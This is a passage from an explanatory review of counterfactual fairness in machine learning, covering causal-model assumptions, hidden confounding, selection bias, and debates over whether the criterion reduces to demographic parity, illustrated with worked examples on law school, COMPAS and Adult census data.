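The intervals were very narrow, and for gradient boosting both ends were the same to a tenth of a percentage point. On the Adult data, the audit found no clear sign of unfairness when the causal order of the variables was unrestricted, but it found strong evidence of unfairness against women when sex and other basic facts had to come first in that order.

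The COMPAS result is hard to reconcile with the zero that Rho and colleagues reported for race. One audit examined the official score, and the other examined newly trained classifiers. The two teams also interpreted the link between race and criminal record differently. Rho and colleagues allowed hidden common causes, which explain the link in their graph. Valério and colleagues assumed there were none. If race must also come first in the causal order, a link that no other variable explains can only mean that race affects the record. Neither dataset contains the information needed to choose between these explanations.

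The narrow intervals also do not account for uncertainty about the equations. Every model in the audit is linear, so within a given graph, a change of race shifts every defendant's number of prior offences by the same amount. Taken literally, this means that a Black defendant with no prior offences would have a negative number of them if he were White. The coin problem also remains. The two coin models can share the same graph, with arrows from A and U to X, so even perfect agreement about the graph would not settle which model is right.

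Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, address both kinds of doubt together. They sort the features into those that A definitely affects, definitely does not affect, and might affect. They extend the bounds of Wu and colleagues to cover every combination of possibilities for the uncertain features. Three uncertain features give only 2³ = 8 combinations to check, however many graphs are possible, and the sorting needs only the part of the graph around A and some statistical tests. They use the worst case as a penalty when they adjust a classifier. The resulting bounds are wider, because each uncertain feature adds possibilities to a range that was already wide. The method also relies on the tests to sort the features correctly, and Su and colleagues show that one wrongly reversed arrow can put a feature in the wrong group.

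### Matching people instead of modelling them

Some researchers try to do without a causal graph. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, a study of credit decisions, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) replace each applicant's counterfactual with the most similar real applicant in the other group who has the same recorded outcome, such as having repaid a loan. Similarity depends only on financial features that experts choose because they reflect the ability to repay, are legal to use and are not strong proxies for the protected attribute.

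They then compare how much each feature contributed to the two predictions. A lender might approve a man mainly because of his credit score and a similar woman mainly because of her employment history. Comparing only approvals would not reveal this difference. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants, three existing fairness methods gave about 90% of applicants the same prediction as their match but with clearly different feature contributions. Adding a penalty for such differences during training reduced that share to 17%.

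This is a useful check for inconsistent treatment, and it compares real applicants rather than invented records. But it does not test fairness as the 2017 paper defined it, because two people in different groups with the same score can have different latent variables, as in the earlier example where X = A + U. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge this, writing, "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity".

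If someone reads the matches as counterfactuals, the list of financial features replaces the graph in determining what stays fixed when the group changes. Holding these features fixed is right only if the protected attribute does not affect them, or if any effect it has on them is acceptable. In the coin example, matching on X would give the correct counterfactual under the first model and the wrong one under the second.

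This can hide the kind of prejudice in the earlier bank example. If an employer turned away a qualified woman and left her with a low income, her match would be a man with an equally low income. If the bank rejects both for the same reason, the comparison finds nothing wrong. Matching on the recorded outcome also requires the assumption that repayment is a fair standard, which the employer's prejudice could undermine too.

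The choice of features is also open to dispute. Popoola and Sheppard included age and number of dependants for the German data. For the Adult data, they left out education and marital status because these might be proxies for sex, but kept occupation, even though they warn that some occupations are unbalanced between groups. They acknowledge that a different list could produce different matches and scores. An auditor can measure how close each match is on the chosen features, but a close match does not show whether discrimination helped produce those features.

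## Are the latent variables really independent of race and sex?

Kusner and colleagues assume in their law school model that a student's knowledge, K, is independent of race and sex. The records don't support this assumption over the alternatives, because a model in which one group knows more on average can fit the scores just as well. Such a model can also imply different counterfactuals.

### Where does a gap in scores come from?

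In the earlier exam example, X = 2A + U, and U has the same distribution in both groups. Members of group 1 therefore score two points more on average, entirely because of A. Now suppose that part of this gap, δ, lies in the latent variable instead. Call the new latent variable V = U + δA, and reduce the effect of A to match:

X = (2 − δ)A + V.

Every applicant has the same score as before, so no one can determine δ from a dataset of A and X. The table shows what each choice of δ implies for the applicant from group 1 who scored 5, assuming her V would stay the same if her group changed.

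| δ | Equation | Her V | Her score in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X = 2A + V | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | X = A + V | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | X = V | 5 | 5 |

The same shift works in the law school model. Let R be 1 for students of one race and 0 for everyone else. Add δ to the knowledge of the students with R = 1, and subtract δ times the weight of knowledge from each race coefficient. For undergraduate grades,

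k_G(K + δR) + (r_G − δk_G)R = k_G K + r_G R.

The δ terms cancel here and in the equations for the LSAT score and the first-year average, so the model fits the records exactly as well as before.

Having three scores helps a little, because δ has to be the same in all three equations. Assuming independence means choosing δ = 0. A modeller who believes that the LSAT treats everyone alike can instead set δ to r_L/k_L, which removes race from the LSAT equation but will usually leave some effect of race on the other two scores. One who believes this about undergraduate grades would choose r_G/k_G. The data determine how these choices are related, but not which is right.

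That choice is partly moral. In 2016, the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian described two opposing beliefs about such gaps. One, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, so any gap in the measurements comes from bias. The other, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect those qualities accurately. A modeller who sets δ to 0 adopts the first belief and corrects for the whole gap, while one who leaves the scores uncorrected adopts the second. If the first belief is wrong, some applicants get a correction they don't need, and if the second is wrong, the school repeats an old disadvantage. The scores alone cannot show which belief is right, but other evidence might, such as a study of how the exam was written and marked.

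The groups can differ in knowledge on the day of the exam without violating independence. Suppose that race affects schooling, and that worse schools lower one group's knowledge. Knowledge is then a descendant of race, so it changes in the counterfactual too. Changing R from 0 to 1 moves undergraduate grades by δk_G through knowledge and by r_G − δk_G directly. The total is r_G, as in the original model, so the original predictor is still fair. Independence rules out only a gap that race did not cause, such as one that arises because race and knowledge share a cause.

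Rho and colleagues use the term *spurious effect* for this kind of gap. It is the difference that would remain between the groups if everyone had the same value of A:

P(Y_{A←0} = y | A = 1) − P(Y_{A←0} = y | A = 0).

In the table, this remaining difference in average scores is δ. Their analysis of COMPAS found a positive spurious effect on the risk scores of African-American defendants, while the law school model assumes no spurious effect.

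Ball (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, simulated what happens when a modeller trusts a biased measurement. In his data, A affected a feature directly, but the modeller's graph left out that arrow, as it might if the modeller assumed a standardised test was fair by definition. The inferred latent variable was then roughly the true one plus the omitted effect of A, so the predictor became less fair as that effect grew. The loss of fairness was smaller when A also strongly affected a second recorded feature that influenced the first, because adjusting for the second feature then removed much of A's influence as well.

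### Hidden causes that the features share

Latent variables can also depend on one another. A wealthy family might pay for a better college and for exam tutoring, which would raise both their child's grades and LSAT score. If the data don't include family wealth, the error terms for grades and LSAT score will be correlated. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball, Kusner, Silva and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how much unfairness such a hidden cause could produce.

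They start with a working model of the law students, in which race (A) affects undergraduate grades (G), and both affect the LSAT score (L):

G = f(A) + ε_G

L = h(A, G) + ε_L

The working model assumes that the two errors are unrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues fit it to the data and train a predictor g on each student's residuals, as at level 3.

They then fit an alternative model with the same arrows but with a correlation p between the errors. The data cannot determine p, so the analyst chooses it. The alternative model plays the part of the truth and generates the grades and LSAT score each student would have had if their race were different. Kilbertus and colleagues calculate residuals for these counterfactual scores using the working model, as an unsuspecting developer would, and pass them to g. If ε_i stands for student i's residuals and ε_i′ for the counterfactual ones, the unfairness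 is the average squared change in the prediction:

(1/n) Σ_i (g(ε_i) − g(ε_i′))².

Repeating this for many values of p gives a curve. An expert can then judge whether a correlation large enough to cause unacceptable unfairness is plausible.

The worst case is harder to find with more than two features, because it may be impossible to set every correlation to its maximum at once. Kilbertus (2021) gives an example with three errors in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. If the first error has a correlation of p with each of the other two, and those two are uncorrelated, p cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. For such cases, the 2019 paper uses an algorithm that adjusts all the correlations step by step to maximize the unfairness within a chosen limit.

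Kilbertus and colleagues applied the method to the law students and to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). For the NHS staff, they predicted overall health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. In both cases, the curve of unfairness against correlation jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed fairly level over a wide range and rose again near the end. For the law students, it was fairly level between correlations of about 0.1 and 0.9, and negative correlations caused less unfairness than positive ones.

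The supposedly fair predictor always scored lower on unfairness than two ordinary predictors, one that used every recorded variable and one that left out race. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors differently. They calculated how far those predictions were from the supposedly fair predictor's on the real records, rather than how much they moved when a person's race was changed. By this measure, a predictor that gave everyone the same number would look unfair, even though its predictions could never change with race. The results therefore don't show that the latent-variable method is fairer than the alternatives when there is hidden confounding.

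Ball's earlier thesis used the same measure for every predictor. He divided the total change in predictions when race changes by the total change in outcomes, so 0 means no unfairness and 1 means about as much unfairness as in the outcomes. He tested it on simulated Black and White law students.

| Predictor | Unfairness | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.007 | 0.722 |
| Unaware | 0.839 | 0.730 |
| Level 3 | 0.005 | 0.892 |
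| Level 2 | 0.013 | 0.924 |
| Constant | 0.000 | 1.033 |

The latent-variable predictors do far better in this like-for-like comparison. But Ball simulated the students from a fitted level 3 model, so the method's main assumptions held by design.

The 2019 curves are also puzzling in themselves, because a correlation between the errors should not make this predictor unfair at all if the errors are independent of race. To see why, suppose the truth is

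G = 2A + ε_G

L = A + 0.5G + ε_L

and that, because of a hidden common cause, ε_L is higher by 0.5 on average for every extra point of ε_G. A developer who regresses L on A and G will credit G with this extra 0.5. The estimated weight of G is then 1 instead of 0.5, and the estimated direct effect of A is 0 instead of 1.

Both weights are wrong, but the errors cancel out. A student with A = 1, ε_G = 1 and ε_L = 2 has grades of 3 and an LSAT score of 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5, so the developer calculates residuals of 3 − 2 = 1 and 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. With A = 0, her grades would be 1 and her LSAT score 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which gives the same residuals, 1 and 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. A raises the LSAT score by 2 points in total under either set of weights, and the developer needs only that total to be right.

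The same cancellation occurs whenever the errors follow bell-shaped distributions, as Kilbertus and colleagues assumed, and each feature's equation is flexible enough to include race and all the earlier features. Both experiments appear to meet these conditions. An exact calculation should then give zero unfairness for every p, so the unfairness in the curves probably comes from how Kilbertus and colleagues fitted the models, for example the penalty they placed on large weights. They suspected that a small misspecification caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the rise at the end. In Ball's simulations, too, a hidden factor that affected the features and the outcome but had no connection with A made the predictor less accurate but no less fair.

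The wrong weights do matter for path-specific fairness. Suppose the school accepts any influence of race that passes through undergraduate grades, and predicts from those grades and the LSAT residual. In the example, the developer believes that race has no direct effect on the LSAT score, when the effect is really one point. If we hold the student's grades at 3 and change her race, the direct effect lowers her LSAT score by one point. Her residual falls by the same amount, and her prediction changes. Kilbertus's thesis explains how to adapt the method to path-specific fairness, but its two experiments don't cover that case.

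### Hidden factors connected with race

Ball found a different result when the protected attribute A influenced the hidden factor. In his example, the hidden factor is whether a student goes to a private or a state school, which is not recorded. Race affects the type of school, with a quarter of one group and three quarters of the other going to private schools. The type of school then affects four test scores and the outcome.

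Suppose the kind of school a student attends changes the score on one test by four points, and the share of students attending each kind differs by 50 percentage points between two racial groups. Race then accounts for two points on average, so the regression subtracts two points from everyone in one group. This correction is right on average but wrong for every student, because changing a particular student's race would either change the school, and the score by four points, or change neither. The inferred latent variable therefore changes with race, and the predictions can change too. In Ball's simulations, unfairness was greatest when the school had a strong effect on both the scores and the outcome, and it disappeared when either effect was zero.

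Hidden factors may also be related to race without being caused by it. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, consider prison sentences, where family background, housing and birthplace may be related to both race and sentence length. Unlike Kilbertus and colleagues, they allow for hidden causes of the protected attribute and don't assume additive noise.

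Schröder and colleagues limit the strength of these hidden causes with a number Γ. When Γ is 1, each hidden cause is equally common in both groups among people with the same recorded background. As Γ grows, the groups may differ more. If the groups are the same size, Γ is 2, and 30% of people grew up in poor housing, the share in either group could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. For each Γ, they calculate the largest and smallest possible direct, indirect and spurious effects of race, and they train a neural network to keep the worst case close to zero.

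In one simulation with a hidden cause of both A and the outcome, the direct effect of A on an ordinary network's predictions was between 0.06 and 0.14. A network trained for fairness under the assumption that there were no hidden causes reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.06, and the new method reduced it to between 0.00 and 0.01. Schröder and colleagues also used a survey of US prisoners to predict drug offenders' sentences. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the new one predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in the survey, so this example shows how the method can be used but can't confirm that its results are correct.

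The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough, and choosing Γ takes the same kind of expert judgement as choosing p. It also covers a different standard from the 2017 definition. Schröder and colleagues limit average effects within a group, so their condition does not ensure that each person's prediction would stay the same. They also limit the spurious effect, which the 2017 definition does not restrict because race does not cause it.

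Many newer methods, including the audit by Valério and colleagues, still assume that there are no hidden common causes. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) makes the same assumption and explains that some techniques can use extra variables to correct for hidden common causes, but only when estimating population averages. Counterfactual fairness requires an estimate for each individual.

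### Who gets into the data

Even if the latent variables are independent of A in a whole country, they may not be in a dataset that covers only some of its people. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, build their criticism on this point. They begin with what independence implies. If the features are a function of A and U, the features a person would have with A set to a depend only on U. When U is unrelated to A, and nothing causes A, these potential features must be unrelated to the A people actually have:

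P(X_{A←a} = x | A = a) = P(X_{A←a} = x | A = a′).

This condition is called *ignorability*. Medical researchers obtain it by assigning treatments at random. Because only chance decides who is treated, the untreated patients would have done about as well as the treated ones if they had received the treatment.

Law school applicants are not a group of people who were assigned a sex at random and who all then applied. Ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, all of them would still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied, and that their results as a group would match those of the women who did apply. Fawkes and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the same claim about the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education. Most of the men at college then would probably not have gone if they had been born female.

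They also describe a case in which the method seems plainly unfair. Suppose the protected attribute is a disability that halves the time a person can study each day. Someone who still gets through college, takes the LSAT and does well enough to apply is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. Yet the model treats this person as an average applicant.

For example, suppose talent, U, is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, with or without the disability. A person without the disability scores U, and a person with it scores U − 2. Only people who score at least 1 apply. Everyone without the disability applies, and their average score is 2.5. Among people with the disability, only those with a talent of 3 or 4 apply. They score 1 and 2, an average of 1.5.

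An analyst who sees only the applicants, and assumes that talent is independent of the disability, will conclude that the disability lowers scores by one point, when it actually lowers them by two. An applicant with the disability who scored 2 would have scored 4 without it, but the analyst calculates a counterfactual score of 3. On average, the applicants with the disability would have scored 3.5 without it, one point more than the other applicants, but the analyst's correction raises their average only to 2.5, the same as the other applicants'.

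Fawkes and colleagues then work out when ignorability survives selection. They assume that it holds in the general population, and let S be 1 for people who are in the dataset. A model with independent latent variables can give the right counterfactuals for the people in the data only if, for everyone with features x in group a,

P(S_{A←a} = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S_{A←a′} = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′).

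Each numerator is this person's chance of entering the data under one value of A, and each denominator is the overall rate for the group with that value. In the disability example, everyone without the disability applies, but only half of the people with it do. The condition would require the disability to halve each person's chance of applying, but it has no effect on the more talented half and stops the rest from applying.

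The condition holds for a census with no exclusions and for a random sample. Otherwise, it holds only if selection happens to change everyone's chances in exactly the right proportion, which Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect. They argue that the law school data don't meet the condition because people with good grades and LSAT scores are more likely to apply. The records also leave out rejected applicants, so admission was a second selection, presumably based on the same scores.

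### Rejecting independence in the Adult data

Researchers can test this condition on some datasets. If it holds, a woman's chance of entering the data can be no higher than the overall rate for women divided by the overall rate for men, because her chance under the other value of A cannot exceed 1. They can calculate this ratio without knowing either rate, by comparing the shares of women and men in the dataset with their shares in the population.

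Women make up about 33% of the Adult data and men 67%, while the US population in 1994 was about 50.9% female and 49.1% male. The limit is

(0.33 × 0.491) / (0.67 × 0.509) ≈ 0.475.

The people who compiled the dataset took everyone in a set of census records who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman in those records who met the rules had a 100% chance of entering the data. If the latent variables were independent of sex, no woman could have had more than a 47.5% chance. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that no model with latent variables independent of sex can give the right counterfactuals for these people, whatever the true causes of income are.

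This is a stronger result than the usual warning that an assumption is untestable. It depends on treating the census records as the population and assuming that ignorability holds there. Fawkes and colleagues accept this assumption for birth sex, which is close to random, though they admit even this is an approximation. If ignorability failed in the population too, a model that assumed it would be no better justified.

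The test is inconclusive for the other two datasets that Fawkes and colleagues consider, because neither has a known rule that guaranteed any woman a place, which could be compared with the limit. The limit for women is 0.421 in the German credit data. For the law school data, the paper gives both 0.753 and 0.789, and its stated percentages produce 0.789. Fawkes and colleagues stress that passing the test would not be evidence of ignorability.

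Fawkes and colleagues consider two other useful meanings that the method's counterfactuals might have, and both raise problems. The counterfactuals might describe only people who would have entered the data as either sex, but nobody can tell who those people are. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients die of other causes during a trial, because they cannot tell which patients would have survived both with and without the treatment. The counterfactuals might instead describe a change of sex at the moment of application. The applicant's grades and LSAT score already exist by then, so the right counterfactual would change only the recorded sex, but the model changes the scores too. Fawkes and colleagues argue that without a causal meaning, a predictor built with this method guarantees only demographic parity in the data used to fit it.

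Selection also affects simpler fairness measures. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use and found selection bias in 85% of them. They also looked for outcomes that poorly measure what the user cares about, such as arrests used to measure crime, and for the organisation's own policies that influence the outcome, such as a bank's interest rates. Every dataset had at least one of the three problems.

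Their method sets a limit on each problem, such as the largest share of people who might be missing, then searches for the highest and lowest unfairness possible among all the causal models that fit. For a predictor trained to satisfy equalised odds on the Adult data, allowing up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong and 5% of people to be missing raised the upper limit on unfairness to the highest value the measure can take. Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it does not use the outcome. The method can also handle counterfactual fairness, expressed as the probability that a change of group would change the prediction, but the comparison across the 14 datasets covers only group measures. The comparison therefore shows how much a little selection can matter, but does not measure the damage to predictors built from latent variables.

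### Models with dependent latent variables

Fawkes and colleagues think ignorability is implausible for race, even in the general population. In the United States and many other countries, a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, and these affect almost everything that researchers measure later. Adding the parents' race to the protected attributes does not help much, because their race is correlated with the same things one generation earlier. Fawkes and colleagues leave aside the philosophical question of whether race can be a cause in this sense.

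A correct causal model may still exist, but its latent variables depend on A, which makes it much harder to find. Under ignorability, the actual scores of men at least show how women as a group would have scored if they had been men. Without ignorability, even that group-level counterfactual is unknown. Many standard methods for estimating causal effects from a graph, including those used in two published path-specific analyses of the Adult data, also assume independent latent variables.

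A modeller could add a dependence between the latent variables U and the protected attribute A, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that an arbitrary choice of dependence would be contentious because nobody could tell how it affected fairness. In the disability example, the correct model makes talent one point higher among applicants with the disability. The applicants' scores fit this model and the one that assumes independence equally well, and only information about the people who never applied could show which is right.

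## Does counterfactual fairness differ from equal rates between groups, and what does it cost?

Most of the causal models described so far assume that the latent variables are independent of the protected attribute, A. Under that assumption, predictions based only on latent variables have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. A developer can check and enforce demographic parity without a causal model, so building one is wasted effort if counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.

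### The argument that they are equivalent

Kusner and colleagues had already connected the two standards in their 2017 supplement. Suppose X = αA + e, where the error e is independent of A. A and X determine e exactly, so a predictor that uses only e satisfies demographic parity. Their Lemma 2 shows more generally that a predictor satisfies parity if A and X determine all the latent variables it uses, and if any recorded features it uses are independent of A given those latent variables. They take for granted that the latent variables are independent of A.

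Kusner and colleagues added that parity need not follow when the record leaves the latent variables uncertain. The earlier example with a pass mark of 3 violates parity for this reason, but its averaged predictions are also counterfactually unfair, so it does not show that the two standards differ.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity imply each other. Their main premise is that latent variables are independent of the protected attribute A. By definition, nothing in the model causes the latent variables, and in every causal model they knew of, nothing caused A either. They also defend the premise on moral grounds, because they take the latent variables to represent what is within a person's control and think it would be wrong for a person's worth to depend on race.

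To get from counterfactual fairness to parity, they average both sides of the definition over all the records in group a, which removes X from the condition. Since U has the same distribution in every group, A drops out of the condition too. This leaves

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y).

The left side is the distribution of predictions in group a and the right side is the distribution in group a′, so parity holds. Fawkes and colleagues had independently proved the same implication a few months earlier.

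For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity. They call its output u, treat u as the latent variable, and define a new predictor that returns u. Parity makes u independent of A, as the premise requires. Changing A does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

They also compared six predictors on the law school data. Two were simple parity methods that adjust the predictions of an ordinary regression. One rescales the predictions so that every group has the same mean and spread, and the other gives the same prediction to people who have the same rank within their own groups. The table shows each predictor's error and the p-value from a test for differences between four groups defined by race and sex. A very small p-value is strong evidence against parity.

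| Predictor | RMSE | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rescaled predictions | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Matched ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The simple methods were more accurate than level 2 and needed no causal model. Level 3 was even more accurate but violated parity, because its residuals were not independent of race and sex. A regression can make the average residual equal across groups without making the distributions of residuals equal.

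There are two reasons to be cautious about the accuracy figures. The predictor that Rosenblatt and Witter call level 1 uses every feature except race and sex, so it is really fairness through unawareness, as Silva points out. Its error of 0.933 is also well above the 0.894 to 0.909 that other researchers found for such a predictor, which suggests something went wrong in training it.

### Why parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness

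Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest causal graph,

A → X ← U → Ŷ,

where nothing connects A with U. It need not do so if A and U share a hidden cause, or if the predictor also uses features that A does not affect but that differ between the groups, such as year of birth in the earlier example. Path-specific fairness can also permit unequal rates, such as those that result from women's choice of department.

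He rejects the other direction altogether. Rosenblatt and Witter's u is a number their predictor calculated, so it does not cause anyone's exam score, even if they call it a latent variable.

Suppose applicants have a strength, U, of 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally common in both groups. Worse schools lower the scores in group 1, by more for some applicants than for others.

| Strength (U) | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 |
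|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 |

One law school admits the half of each group with the highest scores. Another admits everyone with a strength of 3 or 4. Both admit 50% of each group, so both satisfy parity, but only the second is counterfactually fair. The first rejects an applicant from group 1 with a strength of 3 who would have scored 70 and been admitted if she had belonged to group 0. It also admits applicants from group 1 with a strength of 2 whom it would have rejected if they had belonged to group 0.

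Standard corrections do not help here. Subtracting each group's average score, 65 in group 0 and 55 in group 1, leaves residuals of −15, −5, 5 and 15 in both groups. These residuals are independent of A, and matching ranks gives the same result. A school can be fair only if it knows that a score of 50 in group 1 reflects more strength than a score of 60, and it cannot learn this from the scores.

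Silva's own counterexample uses bell-shaped distributions. The prediction is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score exceeds their group's average, which always satisfies parity. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores people would get in one group and in the other. For someone with a prediction of 2, the counterfactual prediction has mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ is 1, the counterfactual prediction is exactly 2 and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, the counterfactual prediction averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. As with the two coin models, even an experiment could not determine ρ.

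The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor satisfying parity may be unfair once someone has specified a causal model, and explain that their theorem lets them build a model of their choice. The theorem is valid as a result about what an analyst can construct, but it does not protect the applicant with a strength of 3, because her scores depend on how schools actually treated her and not on the analyst's model.

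Rosenblatt and Witter also object that the three levels reorder people within a group. In a sample of 40 Black men from the law school data, they found that the parity methods kept the ordinary regression's order, while the three levels changed it a lot. They argue that people will trust an algorithm more if it preserves this order. Silva replies that the levels' rankings should differ because the levels use different information and the features predict grades poorly. He found that an ordinary regression's ranking also agreed only weakly with students' actual first-year grades. In the example above, a fair school has to change the order, because it must prefer an applicant with 50 to one with 60.

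In Silva's view, the causal definition's contribution is its filter on information, but the filter works only if the causal model is right. Fawkes and colleagues point out that if the model's counterfactuals are wrong, only parity in the data remains. They also show that all truly fair predictors satisfy parity only if ignorability holds among the people in the dataset. The level 3 results suggest that a poorly fitting model may not provide even parity.

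### Which group measure matches which cause of bias?

Counterfactual fairness can also coincide with group measures other than parity. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that which measure it coincides with depends on how A came to be associated with the outcome Y. Anthis and Veitch consider three cases.

The first is *measurement error*. Suppose race does not affect whether people commit crimes, but does affect whether the police report the crimes. The recorded outcome is then biased, but race is independent of the features it does not affect. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only those features, so it satisfies demographic parity.

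The second is *selection on the label*. A hospital may have laboratory results mainly for people who are ill or well off, so illness and wealth are associated among the patients in its data even if they are unrelated in the population. Any feature that predicts illness is then associated with wealth too, but only through illness. That association disappears among patients with the same diagnosis, and in this case counterfactual fairness matches equalised odds.

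The third is *selection on predictors*. A bank may have data only on people who chose it because of their finances and their group. Among its customers, finances and group are then associated, and group is linked to repayment through finances. In this case, counterfactual fairness matches *calibration*, which requires the outcome to be equally common in every group among people with the same prediction.

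To test this, Anthis and Veitch added an invented protected attribute to the Adult census data and introduced each kind of bias in turn. The table shows, to two decimal places, how far a counterfactually fair predictor was from satisfying each group measure.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
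| Selection on predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In each case, only the predicted measure was close to zero. An auditor who enforced parity regardless of the source of the bias would often enforce the wrong criterion.

With measurement error, the counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% compared with 82.8%), but more accurate on data without the bias (82.0% compared with 80.3%). Anthis and Veitch prove that the fair predictor is the most accurate possible in the unselected population when selection on predictors caused the association. This also holds for selection on the label if the outcome is equally common in both populations. A loss of accuracy on biased data may therefore occur only because the predictor no longer reproduces the bias.

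These matches depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that the association between A and Y is "purely spurious", meaning that neither affects the other. This excludes the law school model, in which race affects first-year grades. The second is *faithfulness*, which means that causal effects never cancel out exactly. Researchers usually defend it by arguing that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but an algorithm that enforces parity produces cancellation by design. In the example with four strengths, a change of group helps applicants with a strength of 2 and harms those with a strength of 3, and these effects cancel to give the unfair school equal rates. A parity check can expose an unfair predictor in the right setting, but passing it is much weaker evidence of fairness if the predictor was trained to pass.

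### Parity among people with the same latent variable

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* finds an equivalence that does not rely on faithfulness. It requires parity separately at each value of the latent variable:

P(Ŷ ≤ y | U = u, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | U = u, A = a′).

In the example with four strengths, the unfair school violates this condition because, among applicants with a strength of 3, it admits everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1.

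The equivalence assumes that U is independent of A and that the record determines U. It also uses a counterfactual that redraws chance events, such as a noisy neighbour distracting a student from her homework, whereas the usual counterfactual keeps them fixed. Fairness then means that students with the same ability face the same range of predictions, though each student's own prediction can change.

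The method adjusts an existing predictor without retraining it. It ranks each student among members of their own group with similar ability, then averages the predictions for students at that rank in each group. Because few students have exactly the same ability, the method sorts them into ability intervals. With narrower intervals, the students being compared are more alike, but there are fewer of them. At the best width, the bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

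In a simulation, ability raised the feature X in one group and lowered it in the other. A method that enforced only overall parity treated people with high X alike, although high X indicated high ability in one group and low ability in the other. This method was more accurate than the new one but remained counterfactually unfair.

On the law school data, whether enforcing overall parity reduced or increased counterfactual unfairness depended on where the latent variable came from. With the level 2 model, overall parity removed about 91% of the ordinary predictor's counterfactual unfairness and the new method removed about 99%, with almost the same error. With a latent variable from an autoencoder, overall parity made the measured unfairness 16.6 times as large, while the new method cut it by 80% but left 77% of the gap between the groups.

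### Can a fair policy be worse for everyone?

The harshest estimate of the cost comes from Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They study decisions instead of predictions. A college can admit only a share b of its applicants, and its decision makers value two things, graduates and diversity. The value of admitting someone with record x is

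u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, 0 otherwise).

The number λ is zero or positive and differs between decision makers. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if every decision maker prefers some other policy that is feasible for the college. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying counterfactual fairness, or any of several other causal definitions, are almost always strongly Pareto dominated.

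The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy admits the most promising applicants in each group, down to some cutoff. A fairness condition and the limit on places usually fix all the cutoffs. The fairness condition must also hold for the remaining kinds of applicant, which would take a coincidence once the cutoffs are fixed. "Almost always" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions exist but are as rare as hitting one exact point on a line at random.

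Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 100,000 hypothetical college applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. The best counterfactually fair policy is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission, b, whatever their score.

To see why, let d(x) be the chance of admission for record x, and let x\* be a record with the highest chance. Fairness requires

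d(x\*) = Σ_x d(x) P(X_{A←a′} = x | x\*),

where the sum covers all records in the other group. The right side is an average of the chances this applicant might have had in that group. An average can equal the highest chance only if every chance in it is equally high. If the applicant could have had any score in the other group, then everyone in that group must have the highest chance. Applying the equation to all the other applicants gives them the same chance too. If the college also knew each applicant's age, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by score.

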